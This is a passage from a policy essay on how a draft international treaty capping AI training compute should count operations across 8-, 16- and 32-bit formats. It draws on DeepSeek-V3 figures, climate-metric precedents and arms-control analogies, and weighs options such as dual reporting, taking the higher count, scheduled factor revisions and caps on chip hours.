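Reporting a run's components would create paperwork and a risk of leaks, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often treat their token counts and model designs as trade secrets. The extra burden would be small under the draft treaty, which already requires the developer of any run above 10^22 operations to give officials supervised access to all its training code and data. But the regulator cannot tell from a list of components alone whether a run is legal, and still needs a rule for adding them up.

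#### Publish two totals

The developer could report both the plain count and the 16-bit equivalent, as Ocko and her co-authors suggested for GWP20 and GWP100. For DeepSeek-V3, these would be 3.3 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The only extra work would be recording the precision of each part of the model.

Reporting two totals would show where the choice of factor matters. Both of DeepSeek-V3's totals exceed the 10^24 cap, so its status doesn't depend on the dispute about precision. The totals would fall on opposite sides of the cap only for 8-bit runs with between 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations, and for 4-bit runs with between 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. But as with the dairy farm, the law would still have to say which total counts when only one exceeds the cap, because otherwise a developer would quote the lower total and an inspector the higher one.

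#### Take the higher of two counts

When the counting rules give different totals, the draft treaty uses the higher one. Climate policy seems to have no close precedent for this, since governments normally choose one metric for the official total. A state would do something similar if it calculated each facility's emissions under both GWP20 and GWP100 and applied its reporting threshold to the larger figure.

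This protects the cap from a conversion factor that is too low. DeepSeek-V3 would count as 3.3 × 10^24 regardless of the value assigned to an 8-bit operation, and a new 2-bit format would need no new rule. Developers who use long number formats, for example in scientific models that need 32-bit precision, would be at a disadvantage because their operations would count double even if the extra precision added no danger.

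The higher total is also harder to interpret. If a climate regulator used the higher factor for each gas, methane would get its 20-year factor and PFC-14 its 100-year factor, and the sum would not represent the heat trapped over any single period. The draft treaty has the same problem if officials apply "whichever is higher" to each operation instead of the whole run. Such a rule also doesn't help when both counts are too low, as they would be if a developer left out a teacher model or found a much better algorithm.

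#### Fix the factors and revise them on a schedule

A compute treaty could fix a conversion factor for each number format, as the Kyoto Protocol did for each gas, and review the list on a set schedule. Developers could plan with confidence, but the factors would lag behind the evidence.

Number formats change much faster than estimates of methane's effect. Casper and colleagues suggest revising standards quarterly or twice a year, whereas the Paris rules can go for years without an update. With quarterly revisions, many training runs would begin under one factor and end under another. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took almost two months, and Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. The simplest solution would be for each run to keep the factor that applied when officials approved it.

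Developers could exploit revisions to the conversion factor by starting large runs just before an unfavourable one. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about models that were legal under the old factor. It could adapt a provision in the draft treaty, which treats any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, with a separate limit of 10^23 operations. For DeepSeek-V3, that would allow training on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3 per cent of the original training tokens.

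Regulators could instead leave the factors alone and revise the limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 operations that an international agency could lower as algorithms improve, or raise if it judged this safe. Changing the limit would not correct an error in the factor for a single number format.

#### Limit chip time instead of operations

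The last option is to limit the hours that chips run instead of counting operations. New York's manure-storage thresholds, which are based on the quantity of waste, are a rough precedent.

At the speed of DeepSeek's run, 10^24 operations take about 810,000 H800 hours, so a cap at that level would have allowed just under a third of the run. The same number of hours on a newer chip allows far more training. NVIDIA's B200 reached 1,850 trillion operations per second in 4-bit tests, nearly five times what DeepSeek got from each H800. Part of that gap reflects differences between the models, but most of it is probably a real difference in speed. A regulator could correct for newer hardware by counting H100-equivalent hours, but would then need another conversion rule, based on 16-bit speed, 8-bit speed or TPP.

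A limit measured in time might be easier to enforce than one measured in operations. Aguirre describes chips that stop working after a licensed amount of use, measured "in time, or FLOPs, or possibly tokens", until a regulator renews permission. A clock is probably simpler to build and harder to dispute than an operation counter. But this approach would require such controls in every relevant chip, and older chips might never have them.

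A limit on chip time also depends on finding the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that if dangerous training needed less computing power, the search for hidden facilities would be the first part of an AI treaty to fail. According to the paper, satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of that number. Hidden clusters are a problem for any cap, but especially for one on chip time, because an inspector who obtains the finished model can count its parameters and estimate part of the computation but cannot tell from the model how long the chips ran.

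### A budget and a single line

All these climate precedents come from a system that, unlike a compute cap, lets emitters trade one gas for another within a budget. An error in methane's factor therefore affects every trade involving methane, however far the country is from its limit, though the effect is usually small. If the factor is 10 per cent too high, for example, every methane cut earns 10 per cent too much credit.

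A cap on each training run sets a single threshold, so an error in the conversion factor doesn't affect most runs. Suppose the right factor for an 8-bit operation is between 0.5 and 1. Under a cap of 10^24, the legal status of an 8-bit run is in doubt only if it has between 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 is above that range. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is about 17 times larger than even the mistaken total of 6 × 10^25.

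Within that range, the error determines whether the run is legal. The total includes no other sources whose errors might cancel it out, and many runs are likely to fall within the range because developers will train as close to the limit as they can. In the 32-bit-equivalent estimate, including attention and the parts that DeepSeek kept at 16 bits was enough to move the run from 18 per cent below the cap to 6 per cent above it.

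Arms control is a closer precedent for a compute cap than a carbon budget is. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons each. Like a compute cap, it restricted the size of each event but not the number of events.

A limit of this kind also makes it important to define a single run, because dividing training between two runs can bring both below a cap, whereas a country's total emissions stay the same when they are divided between two factories. Erben and colleagues discuss developers who train several models separately and combine them into one mixture-of-experts model. For simplicity, they would count only the largest of the original models, though they concede that this could hide operations. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^23 operations each would all be legal under the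 draft treaty's cap, and by that method the combined model would still count as 9 × 10^23, although 9 × 10^24 operations had gone into it. They see no evidence that developers do this to avoid thresholds or that it saves compute. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to try, so a cap should add up the operations used to train all the parts.
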